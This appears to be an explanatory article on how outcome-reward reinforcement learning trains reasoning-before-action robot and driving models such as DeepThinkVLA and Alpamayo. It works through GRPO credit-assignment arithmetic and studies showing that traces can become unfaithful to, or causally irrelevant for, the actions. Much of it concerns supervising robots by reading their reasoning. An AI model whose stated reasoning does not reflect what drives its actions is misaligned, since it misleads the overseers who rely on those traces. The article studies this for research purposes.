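# Training Robots by Task Success: What Outcome Rewards Do to the Reasoning That Comes Before Action

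## Robots that write out their reasoning before they act

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Some VLAs also write text before each movement, usually a few sentences that describe the scene and state what the robot should do next. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Developers typically teach a model to write traces by imitation and then improve it by reinforcement learning, often with a reward that depends only on whether the robot completed its task, not on what the trace says. Researchers disagree about how much the trace influences the movement after this training, and the answer matters to anyone who plans to supervise a robot by reading what it writes.

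### From images to movements

The term VLA dates from July 2023, when Google announced a model named RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how it worked. Google sent the model a camera image and a question, such as what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. RT-2 returned a string of numbers giving the gripper's target position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. To train the model, Google had people steer 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months.

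RT-2 in this loop went straight from image and instruction to numbers. A reasoning VLA has an extra step in between. DeepThinkVLA, an open model with 2.9 billion parameters, is a convenient example because its trace is plain text that a researcher can read or replace before the robot moves. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, write the extra step as a product of two probabilities:

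P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

Here V is the image, L the instruction, R the trace and A the actions. The model first writes R one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, then chooses the actions given R. V and L also appear in the second factor, which means the model still has the image and the instruction when it chooses its actions. It could therefore in principle choose well without using R. A bypass is a route from image and instruction to action that does not pass through the trace.

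Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, print a trace that DeepThinkVLA wrote at the start of the simulated task "turn on the stove". The trace begins with the locations of the stove, the knob and the robot arm in the image, and ends with "The immediate goal is to rotate the knob. Turn the knob on the stove." The model then decodes an action chunk, a block of ten movements, in a single pass. Each movement is seven numbers, six for the position and angle of the hand and one for the gripper, so one trace leads to seventy numbers, which drive the arm for ten time steps. The model then receives a new image, writes a new trace and decodes another chunk. Trinh and colleagues cap each attempt at 300 steps, so the model can write up to thirty traces.

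### What the makers promised

Zawalski and colleagues introduced text reasoning to VLAs in 2024 with Embodied Chain-of-Thought. They took the idea from language models, which often do better on hard questions after writing out intermediate steps. They trained a robot policy, the model that turns observations into reasoning and actions, to reason in text before acting. Trinh and colleagues report that the 2024 work presented the written steps as a way to interpret the policy and as a plan that a person could inspect and correct, and that human corrections raised success on the hardest tasks in its experiment. Later systems replaced text with other forms of reasoning, such as predicted future images or internal numerical features, which a person cannot read and rewrite as they can text.

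Writing out reasoning could also improve performance. Many different movements could satisfy one instruction, so Yin and colleagues expect a policy to learn more easily if it first chooses a specific step, such as turning a knob, and then maps that step to a movement. They also expect learning to choose the step to take little training, because the vision-language models inside most VLAs already encode a good deal of knowledge about everyday scenes.

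Yin and colleagues describe the gains from earlier reasoning VLAs as marginal and highly dependent on the task. When they added traces to an existing model, π0-FAST, without changing its decoding method, average success on a standard benchmark fell from 85.5% to 81.3% and the model took four times as long to respond. They attribute this to the single decoder, which had to produce both words and movements one token at a time. DeepThinkVLA instead writes its words in sequence and decodes its movements in parallel.

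### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Large companies now build reasoning into their main robot models. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes it as a model that reasons in natural language before acting and shows that reasoning. When told to sort laundry by color, the model first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else goes in the black one. It then picks a step, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin, and reasons about the detailed motion.

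Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of previous models across more than 200 tasks. In a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked and sorted loose metal brackets with 96% success. A second Gemini model tracked the workflow while 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google did not disclose the number of trials, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, so the 96% figure is hard to assess. The company's product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, credits the model with reasoning but does not mention a readable trace, which was a selling point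 of version 1.5. Only Google's robotics partners have access to the model, so outside researchers have to study open ones.

The main open model family for driving is Alpamayo, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5, a model with 10 billion parameters trained partly by reinforcement learning, on 19 March 2026 (*Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, 2026). NVIDIA's reference page *LLM Info* (August 2026) lists the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, as the latest release. These models write a causal explanation of the chosen maneuver and output a path of 64 points for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA advertises the explanation as a way to inspect and audit driving decisions for safety validation. However, a separate component, the action expert, computes the path from the internal representation of the network that wrote the text. That representation can carry information the text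 leaves out, so the path could bypass the written explanation here too. The Alpamayo models run in data centers, where developers use them to train smaller models for the car.

### Imitation first, then reward for success

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. Each example contains an image, an instruction, a trace and a movement, and developers adjust the model until it reproduces the trace and the movement.

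Most robot datasets contain no reasoning traces, so researchers have to add them. Yin and colleagues picked out the moments in each recorded demonstration when the gripper opened or closed, and had a large commercial model write a trace for each. They then trained a smaller model on those traces to write traces for the frames in between. The demonstrator had therefore already made each movement by the time a model wrote a reason for it. A policy that imitates these pairs learns to produce a plausible reason and a plausible movement, but imitation doesn't force the movement to depend on the reason. Yin and colleagues themselves say that SFT cannot guarantee that the text influences the action, however good the data.

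In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task many times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, earns a reward. An outcome reward depends only on how the attempt ended. Yin and colleagues give 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small term for correctly formatted text (the next section has the formula), but they don't reward what the text means. Outcome rewards are practical because a simulator can check whether the stove is on, whereas grading thousands of reasoning traces would need a judge, which could be wrong. The policy may also find better movements than those in the demonstrations.

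Yin and colleagues ran this stage only in simulation, because trial and error on a physical robot would have involved many unsafe attempts. The model they tested on a physical two-armed robot was trained by imitation alone, and it succeeded in 45% of attempts across three tasks. Their evidence about how reinforcement learning affects reasoning therefore comes only from simulation.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

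Two properties can make a reasoning trace valuable, and a trace can have one without the other. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves task performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action.

Their example is a car that finds a fallen tree across its lane. The model writes in its trace that the adjacent lane is clear and that the dashed line permits crossing, and the car changes lanes. If the trace is faithful, editing the tree out of the image should make the car drive straight on. Suppose it changes lanes anyway, because it learned in training to react to some cue that often accompanies obstacles, such as a slowing vehicle ahead. Suppose also that the model drives better on average with traces than without them, perhaps because the extra text gives the network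 more computation before it chooses a path. Its reasoning is then functional, but the trace about the tree is unfaithful.

Conversely, a trace can be faithful without being functional. Suppose there are two identical bowls on a table and the robot is told to pick up the one beside the plate. The trace names the wrong bowl, and the arm goes to it. The trace is faithful because the arm would have gone to the other bowl if the trace had named that one. It is not functional because a policy that skipped the trace and followed the instruction would have done better.

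In both stories the robot does what its trace announces. Foutter and colleagues treat this agreement, called reasoning-action consistency, as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a policy can write a consistent trace and still compute the action without using it. They therefore separate behavioral faithfulness, which an observer can assess from traces and actions alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an intervention to assess. If a researcher replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the trace of a mechanistically faithful policy, the car must turn right, and the original image must have no remaining influence that could return it to its lane. Few policies are likely to meet this standard fully, and in practice researchers measure how closely the action follows the text.

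People who supervise robots through their traces need faithfulness more than functionality. Trinh and colleagues observe that oversight requires a person to be able to read the policy's intent and correct it in writing. With an unfaithful trace, the supervisor reads a good reason for a movement that had some other cause, and correcting the text may not change what the arm does. An attentive reader of the faithful trace about the wrong bowl would have seen the mistake before the arm moved. In ordinary traffic, a hidden cue and a stated reason usually point to the same maneuver, so the record shows no mismatch. They point to different maneuvers in rare situations, where Foutter and colleagues expect faithfulness to matter most and where a supervisor has the least experience.

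### The test beds

Much of the evidence on robot arms comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites. Trinh and colleagues went through the task files to establish what each suite demands of language:

| Suite | Scenes | Tasks | What the instruction must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | 10 | The goal itself |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | 10 | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate |
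| LIBERO-Object | 10 | 10 | Which object to put in the basket |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | 10 | Little, because the scene fixes the task |

This difference affects how to interpret almost any LIBERO result about traces. In LIBERO-Long, a policy can often infer the task from the image, so a useless or even mistaken trace may do little harm. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction specifies the goal, and errors in the text can do the most harm. Even there, the policy still receives the instruction, so a high score does not show that it used the trace.

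DeepThinkVLA averages 97.0% on LIBERO, which leaves little room for any method to show an improvement. It scores 79.0% on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version that changes the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. It scores 59.3% on RoboTwin 2.0, which simulates two-armed robots in tasks that involve more physical contact and sometimes run to several hundred steps.

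Researchers test the Alpamayo models on driving, either recorded or simulated. With recorded driving they compare the path the model predicts with the path an expert driver took. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in meters between the two paths:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖aₜ − aₜ*‖

where aₜ is the predicted position at time step t, aₜ* is the expert's position and T is the number of steps. On a set of difficult recorded scenes NVIDIA reports an error of 0.916 meters for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.911 for Alpamayo 2 Super, in each case for the best of six predicted paths. A recording plays on regardless of what the model predicts, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator, the chosen path determines what the cameras see next, and an early error carries over into every later decision.

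## How one success reward trains every reasoning and action token

Yin and colleagues publish the formulas and most of the settings for both stages of DeepThinkVLA's training, so readers can follow how one success in the simulator affects the individual words of a reasoning trace.

### Imitating 273,465 annotated frames

The first stage began with the public weights of π0-FAST. Yin and colleagues had produced 273,465 annotated frames from the LIBERO demonstrations and built a separate set of 2,847,856 frames for RoboTwin 2.0. SFT ran for 150,000 updates of 128 examples each. If all the examples came from LIBERO, the model trained on each frame about 70 times.

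Each update lowers a loss called token-level cross-entropy. For one example it has two parts:

Loss = − Σₖ log π(wₖ | V, L, w₁ … wₖ₋₁) − Σₘ log π(aₘ | V, L, R)

Here π is the probability the policy gives to a token, wₖ is the k-th token of the example trace, and aₘ is the m-th action value. As before, V, L and R are the image, the instruction and the trace. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The first sum trains the policy to write the trace and the second trains it to produce the actions, but neither requires the actions to depend on the trace.

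### Why the movements come out in parallel

DeepThinkVLA rounds each action value to one of 2,048 levels and represents each level with its own token, so a chunk of 70 values takes 70 action tokens. Each token of the trace requires a full pass through the network because it depends on the tokens before it. When the trace is complete, the model adds 70 empty slots and fills them all in a single pass. Each slot can draw on the image, the instruction, the whole trace and the other slots, so the model can still bypass the trace and choose actions from the image and instruction alone.

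If a trace has 60 tokens, a decoder that produces everything one token at a time needs 130 passes per chunk, while DeepThinkVLA needs 61. Over the 30 chunks of a 300-step attempt, DeepThinkVLA makes 1,830 passes instead of 3,900. The 60-token length is an assumption, although Yin and colleagues did cap traces at 50 words in their annotation prompt.

The measured response times are consistent with this. DeepThinkVLA took 1.4 times as long to respond as plain π0-FAST, while π0-FAST with traces took four times as long. When Yin and colleagues replaced DeepThinkVLA's trace with placeholders, it took 0.175 times as long as plain π0-FAST, so writing the trace accounts for about seven eighths of its response time.

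Speed matters more in reinforcement learning than in imitation because the policy produces its own training data. Each rollout takes up to thirty rounds of generating text and acting, and developers need fresh rollouts as the policy changes. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on card games and simulated household tasks, and 15,000 environment steps took about 30 hours. At that rate, the two million steps that image-based Atari games usually require would have taken roughly half a year.

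### From success to advantage

The reinforcement learning stage starts from the SFT model. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task in the simulator, and because it samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the attempts differ. Attempt i then earns the reward

rᵢ = α_s · Sᵢ + α_f · Fᵢ

Sᵢ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it did not. Fᵢ is 1 if the reasoning has the correct format and 0 otherwise. The weights α_s and α_f set how much each part counts. Yin and colleagues added the format part to stop the style of the text from drifting, and they keep it small. The whole reward arrives once, at the end of the attempt.

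A raw reward is a poor guide to learning, since one success means little on a task that the policy nearly always completes. Yin and colleagues therefore use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that came from training language models on mathematics. It converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

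Suppose that the policy makes eight attempts, that two succeed, and that all eight have the correct format. Set α_s to 1 and leave out the format term for a moment. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation, which *FIRE-VLA* (2026), a paper on driving models, writes out in full. The sample version would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

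Adding the format term back raises the reward of all eight attempts by α_f. The mean rises by the same amount, so every difference from the mean stays the same and the term cancels. The factor α_s also cancels, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

The strength of the push depends on how rare the outcome was in the group:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
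|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, and all have the correct format, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. This probably happens often on LIBERO, because the SFT model already succeeds in 96.8% of its tests. If its rollouts did equally well, at least three quarters of groups of eight would contain only successes.

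In such groups, the format term also has far more influence than its small weight suggests. If all eight attempts succeed but one has a malformed trace, the rewards differ only by α_f, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales that difference to the same size whatever α_f is. The formula gives the malformed attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone failure among seven successes would get.

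### Limits on each update

Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Two devices keep these changes small. Both appear in the quantity that training maximizes:

J = average over attempts i and tokens j of min( ωᵢⱼ Âᵢ , clip(ωᵢⱼ, 0.8, 1.28) Âᵢ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The ratio ωᵢⱼ is the probability that the current policy gives to token j of attempt i, divided by the probability that the policy gave that token when it made the attempt. The ratio starts at 1. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.28 with 1.28, and the min takes the smaller of the two products.

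If a token that started with a probability of 0.10 belongs to a success with an advantage of +1.73, raising its probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.128. If the token belongs to a failure, lowering its probability helps only until it reaches 0.08. This limits how much a single batch of lucky attempts can change the policy.

The last term penalizes drift from π_SFT, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after imitation. Yin and colleagues include it so that the policy does not forget what it learned in the first stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), which applies GRPO to driving models, gives a formula for estimating it:

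KL ≈ q − log q − 1

where q is the probability of an output under the frozen model divided by its probability under the current policy. An output with an unchanged probability costs nothing. One that has become twice as likely costs 0.19, and one that has become half as likely costs 0.31.

The format term and the KL penalty are the only parts of the objective that directly constrain the text. The format term keeps the trace well formed, and the penalty keeps its wording close to what the imitation stage taught, so a fluent but false sentence can satisfy both.

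### One advantage for 3,900 tokens

The advantage Âᵢ in the objective has an index for the attempt but none for the token. A 300-step attempt has 30 chunks with 70 action values each, or 2,100 action tokens. With the assumed 60 reasoning tokens per chunk, it also has 1,800 reasoning tokens. If the attempt was one of the two successes in the example, all its roughly 3,900 tokens get an advantage of +1.73.

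Suppose the task was to turn on the stove, and before the twelfth chunk the model wrote that the knob was on the left when it was on the right. The arm reached to the right anyway and the stove came on. The 60 tokens of the false trace get +1.73 each, the same as the action tokens that turned the knob. Suppose also that in one of the six failures every trace was accurate, but the gripper slipped at the last moment. All 1,800 reasoning tokens in that attempt get −0.58 each.

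Credit assignment is the problem of working out which choices deserve the reward. GRPO relies on averages over many attempts rather than solving this problem within each one. If the policy succeeds a quarter of the time whether or not the trace is false, a false trace gets +1.73 in a quarter of cases and −0.58 in the rest. The average is zero, so training has no consistent tendency to remove false traces. If attempts with false traces succeeded only 15% of the time, the average would be about −0.23 and false traces would slowly become rarer.

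Yin and colleagues expect this process to select for more functional reasoning. The arithmetic supports this only when a bad trace lowers the chance of success, because otherwise the reward does not favor true traces over false ones. Even a harmful trace may persist for a long time, because all thirty traces in an attempt receive the same advantage.

### Spreading the credit more widely or more narrowly

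In *VLA-Thinker*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) train a model that can also interrupt its reasoning to zoom in on part of the camera image, then continue with the enlarged detail in view. The reward is again success plus a small format term, which here also covers the markers around a zoom request. The same advantage applies to the text, the zoom requests and the movements.

With a single success reward, nobody has to decide in advance which look-ups were necessary. Wang and colleagues argue that the model learns from success when a look-up is worth the effort. But if an attempt succeeds after three pointless look-ups, the reward reinforces all three.

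VLA-Thinker's objective defines the ratio ω for the whole attempt, whereas DeepThinkVLA clips each token's ratio separately. This difference could matter for long attempts. Taken literally, VLA-Thinker's ω is the product of the ratios of all the tokens in the attempt. If each of 3,900 tokens became only 0.01% more likely, the product would be 1.48, well above a limit such as 1.28, and clipping would cut off the update for the entire attempt. VLA-Thinker reaches 97.5% on LIBERO, 6.5 points above the model it was built on. However, the two models differ in their traces, zooming and reinforcement learning, so the gain is weak evidence about this way of assigning credit.

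Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, assign credit turn by turn. A turn is one round of reasoning and action. They train a model with 3 billion parameters using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipping. PPO needs a second estimate, the value V(xₜ), which predicts how much reward will follow from the situation xₜ at turn t. The training first measures how far each turn changed that prediction:

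δₜ = rₜ + γ V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that turn and γ discounts later rewards. It then adds the changes from later turns with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + d · δₜ₊₁ + d² · δₜ₊₂ + …

where d is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the robot knocks over a bowl, and that the predicted reward falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With γ at 1 and no immediate reward, δ for that turn is −0.4. If d is small, most of the blame stays there. Under GRPO, the same turn would get +1.73 if the robot recovered and finished the task as one of two successes in eight. Within the turn, however, ERA's text and movement still share one advantage, so a false sentence before a good movement is reinforced along with it.

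ERA also rewards more than task success. It adds a bonus the first time the robot reaches a subgoal, such as bringing the gripper near the right object, and penalizes commands that the environment cannot carry out. In the arm-control tasks it also rewards accurate visual descriptions, so part of the reward is for the text itself. On household planning tasks that the model had not trained on, success rose from 46% with the success reward alone to 60% with the full reward. On unseen arm-control tasks, which are shorter, the gain was only 2.1 percentage points.

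Chen and colleagues also compared their method of assigning credit per turn with a version of PPO that estimates a separate value for every token. Credit per turn did better, scoring 60% against 48% on household planning and 43.8% against 35.4% on arm control. They attribute the difference to unstable value estimates for single tokens, which mean little on their own. This experiment does not compare credit per turn with GRPO's single advantage for the whole attempt. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) makes a similar comparison for driving and reports that finer credit assignment significantly outperformed GRPO with a reward for the whole trajectory.

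A third option is to give reasoning tokens less weight than action tokens. Zhai and colleagues did this in 2024, before GRPO became common in robotics. They used PPO with rewards from the environment, and their model wrote a thought followed by an action in words, such as "hit" in blackjack. PPO needs the probability of the action, but the model's output also contains the thought, which is much longer. In the household tasks, the log-probability of the thought averaged −20.3 and that of the action −0.4. If they had simply added the two, the wording of the thought would have dominated the update. They therefore scaled it down:

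log π(action taken) ← λ · log π(thought) + log π(action text)

On a simple game of moving a number toward a target, training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5. It failed at 0.7 and above, where the thought dominated, and at 0.1 and below, where Zhai and colleagues say the thought had too little effect on training. They also found that removing the reasoning lowered average success across four card and number games from 45.5% to 24.3%.

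In the example of the eight attempts, a λ of 0.3 would reduce the effective advantage of a successful attempt's reasoning tokens to about +0.52 and leave its action tokens at +1.73. DeepThinkVLA has no such factor. It computes a separate ratio for each token, so a long trace cannot dominate an action token's ratio, but it weights reasoning and action tokens equally. Scaling by λ would weaken the reinforcement of false and accurate traces equally.

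### Why most of this happens in simulation

Besides being safer, simulation makes it easier to repeat a task from the same starting point. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and in VLA-Thinker all attempts in a group start from the same first image. A simulator can restore a scene exactly and run many copies in parallel. On a real table, someone has to put the bowls back after every attempt. If each attempt and its reset took one minute in total, a thousand groups of eight attempts would occupy one robot for about 133 hours.

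The success signal is also easier to obtain in simulation, because the simulator stores the position of every object. A physical setup would need extra sensors, a person, or another model to judge each attempt.

The drawback is that the policy can practice only in scenes that someone has built in a simulator, with that simulator's physics. In *ThinkAct*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) considered using task success as the reward but decided against it, partly because it would have tied their training to specific simulators.

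### Rewards from recorded movements

ThinkAct divides the work between two models. A planner with 7 billion parameters looks at the image, reasons in text and predicts a path of eight points for the gripper across the image. A much smaller action model then moves the arm. Reinforcement learning applies only to the planner, with the reward

r = 0.9 · r_visual + 0.1 · r_format

Half of r_visual depends on how close the first and last points of the path are to those in a recorded demonstration, and half on how closely the whole path matches. Because the reward measures agreement with a recording, no robot has to attempt the task, even in simulation. This let Huang and colleagues include videos of human hands in the training data.

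The reward for the endpoints is lenient. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the image, and each endpoint scores 1 minus the squared distance, so a point off by a fifth of the image's width still scores 0.96. But GRPO compares attempts within a group, so small differences in reward can still produce large advantages.

After this stage, Huang and colleagues freeze the planner and train the action model by imitation. The action model receives the image, the instruction and a compressed numerical version of the plan. The reward therefore trains the reasoning and the predicted path, but not the arm's movements. Because one plan serves for many steps (75 on LIBERO), planning can be slow while control stays fast. The action model can still bypass the plan, however, because it receives the image directly.

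The reward improved results modestly. On SimplerEnv, a simulated manipulation benchmark, average success rose from 56.4% with a planner trained by imitation alone to 60.1% after reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues removed both parts of r_visual and kept only rewards for answering questions, average success was 56.9%, so most of the gain came from the comparison with recorded paths.

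Driving planners commonly use recordings in a similar way. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) sets the reward to minus the average displacement error (ADE) over 6.4 seconds. Its model reasons in internal tokens rather than sentences, but training applies the reward to both reasoning and path tokens, as in DeepThinkVLA. If four predicted paths have errors of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 meters, the mean reward is −1.1 and the advantages are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3.

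This version of GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a group of nearly identical paths produces only a small update. It also has no KL penalty, because training worked best without one.

A reward based on error in meters has two advantages over a success signal. The errors within a group almost always differ, which gives the model something to learn from, whereas eight successes all earn the same reward. Each reward also covers a single decision, consisting of one stretch of reasoning and one path, while a LIBERO reward covers up to thirty decisions.

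Developers have tried several variants of this reward. *LaViPlan* (2025) combines ADE with the error at the final point and a format term, while *More Than Meets the Eye?* rewards location, velocity and format. *FIRE-VLA* uses 1 / (1 + the mean squared distance from the expert's path). This reward changes little far from the expert's path, where a mean squared distance of 9 earns 0.10 and one of 16 earns 0.06. If all the paths in a group are poor, GRPO can still rank them, but learning from the best of them may not lead to a good path. *FIRE-VLA* adds corrective information to training in such cases.

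The main weakness of all these rewards is that they count only the expert's path as correct, although another maneuver may be equally safe. On general driving scenes, *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* reports that reinforcement learning reduced the average error and the error of the most likely path, but not that of the best path among several. For example, a policy may learn to concentrate on turning left at a crossing where the recorded driver turned right.

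Like task success, these rewards do not check the reasoning text directly. Foutter and colleagues point out that the usual training supervises a trace only through its effect on the final action. If two attempts produce the same path, they earn the same accuracy reward, even if one trace mentions the pedestrian at the curb and the other describes a parked truck that isn't there.

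## What theory says about whether the reasoning gets used

DeepThinkVLA takes an image and an instruction, together denoted x, and generates a reasoning trace R with probability π(R | x). It then chooses actions A with probability π(A | x, R). Because the policy still has x when it chooses actions, it may learn to rely on the trace fully, partly or not at all. When the actions follow the trace, changing it would change the movements. If the policy ignores the trace, π(A | x, R) equals π(A | x), and the robot would move the same way whatever the trace contained. Yin and colleagues believe their model follows the trace when it is coherent and otherwise falls back on what it learned to do from images.

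### How hard the reward pulls on the words

Consider a single decision, and leave out the small reward for correct format. Text moves nothing in the simulator, so the reward r depends only on the actions. Let Q(R) be the average reward that the policy earns after writing trace R:

Q(R) = Σ_A π(A | x, R) · r(A)

The expected reward J is the average of Q(R) over all the traces the policy might write. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to raise J, and the derivative of J with respect to those weights has two parts:

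∇J = Σ_R Q(R) · ∇π(R | x) + Σ_R π(R | x) · ∇Q(R)

The first sum is the push on the reasoning tokens and the second is the push on the action tokens. Now suppose the actions ignore the trace. Q(R) is then the same number Q for every trace, so it can move outside the first sum:

Σ_R Q · ∇π(R | x) = Q · ∇ Σ_R π(R | x) = Q · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1 whatever the weights are, and the derivative of a constant is zero. On average, the success reward doesn't push the reasoning tokens in any direction.

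The same result holds over a full attempt. DeepThinkVLA writes each trace from the current image and the instruction, without rereading earlier traces, so an old trace can affect later events only through the movements that followed it. The way GRPO converts rewards into advantages doesn't change the result either, because it uses only the rewards. Clipping and averaging over traces of different lengths can still push the reasoning slightly.

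If the actions depend on the trace, and some traces lead to success more often than others, the first sum is generally not zero, and training tends to favor traces with above-average Q(R). This is the selection of functional reasoning that Yin and colleagues expect. The favored text is useful but may be false, since a false sentence that leads to the right movement has a high Q. A zero gradient doesn't prove that the text has no influence. If one trace leads to a grasp by the rim and another to a grasp by the handle, and both grasps succeed equally often, the reward favors neither trace, even if the policy follows each one closely.

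The KL penalty and the format term still act on a trace that the actions ignore. Chance also affects the trace, because the outcome reward's effect on it is zero only on average. Suppose four of eight traces describe a knob as "round", two of the eight attempts succeed, and the wording makes no difference. Both successes will fall among those four traces 21% of the time (6 of the 28 possible pairs). With advantages of +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure, the four traces then receive about +2.3 in total and the other four about −2.3, so training makes "round" more likely even though it didn't help. Both successes are equally likely to fall among the other four traces, and over many batches the two effects tend to cancel.

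The last influence is a side effect of DeepThinkVLA using the same weights to produce words and movements. An update that improves a grasp also shifts the probabilities of words, and if this makes the text worse, the success reward does not correct it.

The reward can also stop shaping the reasoning even when the actions depend on that reasoning. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, splits each update into a part from the task reward and a part from regularization (penalties such as the KL term). When attempts at the same task earn nearly equal rewards, the task part is weak and regularization dominates. The reasoning then tends to become the same whatever the input. Robot policies that already succeed in most attempts after imitation training are at risk of this problem, because most of their groups of attempts at the same task contain only successes.

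### A mug and a can

Suppose a mug and a can stand on a table and the instruction is to get the mug. During training the policy samples its words at random, and its trace names the mug in 75% of attempts. A policy that follows its text reaches for whichever object the trace names, so Q is 1 after "mug" and 0 after "can". A policy that ignores its text reaches for the mug in 75% of attempts whatever it wrote, so it has the same 75% success rate, but Q is 0.75 after either word.

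Let a single weight z set the probability of writing "mug", with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the expected reward with respect to z, counting only the effect of the words, is

p (1 − p) (Q_mug − Q_can)

For the text-following policy, the slope is 0.75 × 0.25 × 1, or 0.19, and raising z by that amount lifts the share of correct traces from 75% to 78%. For the text-ignoring policy, the slope is zero. Its success rate can still rise because the reward also acts on its action tokens, so it could learn to reach for the mug every time while still writing "can" in a quarter of its traces.

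Testing can hide this. Yin and colleagues test with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the text-ignoring policy would write "mug" every time. Suppose both policies are tested on 100 varied scenes, some asking for the mug and some for the can, and both misidentify the target in the same ten scenes. In those ten, each policy writes the wrong object's name and reaches for that object. Finally, an experimenter swaps the two names in every trace before the arm moves.

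| Result in 100 scenes | Text-following policy | Text-ignoring policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace names the requested object | 90 | 90 |
| Hand goes to the object the trace names | 100 | 100 |
| Robot succeeds | 90 | 90 |
| Robot succeeds after the swap | 10 | 90 |

The swap immediately distinguishes the two policies, which observation alone could not do because they write the same words and make the same movements in every scene before it.

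Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for a similar difference in language models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks, with a reward based on the final answer. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. This measure of causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before the reasoning began. The measure rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

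Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to check, direct answering did about as well or better. The derivation predicts this result, although they did not measure the gradient on the reasoning tokens.

### When reinforcement learning produces thinking at all

DeepThinkVLA must produce a reasoning trace before every action chunk. By contrast, Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when training would lead an agent to think if it can choose between thinking and acting. In model-free methods such as GRPO, the agent learns from rewards without building a model that predicts what its actions will do.

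The "thought MDP" extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards. It adds a thought state and thought actions, which change only the thought state. Each thought action earns no reward and takes a time step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount γ below 1. In a language model, the thought state is the text the model has written that isn't part of its answer.

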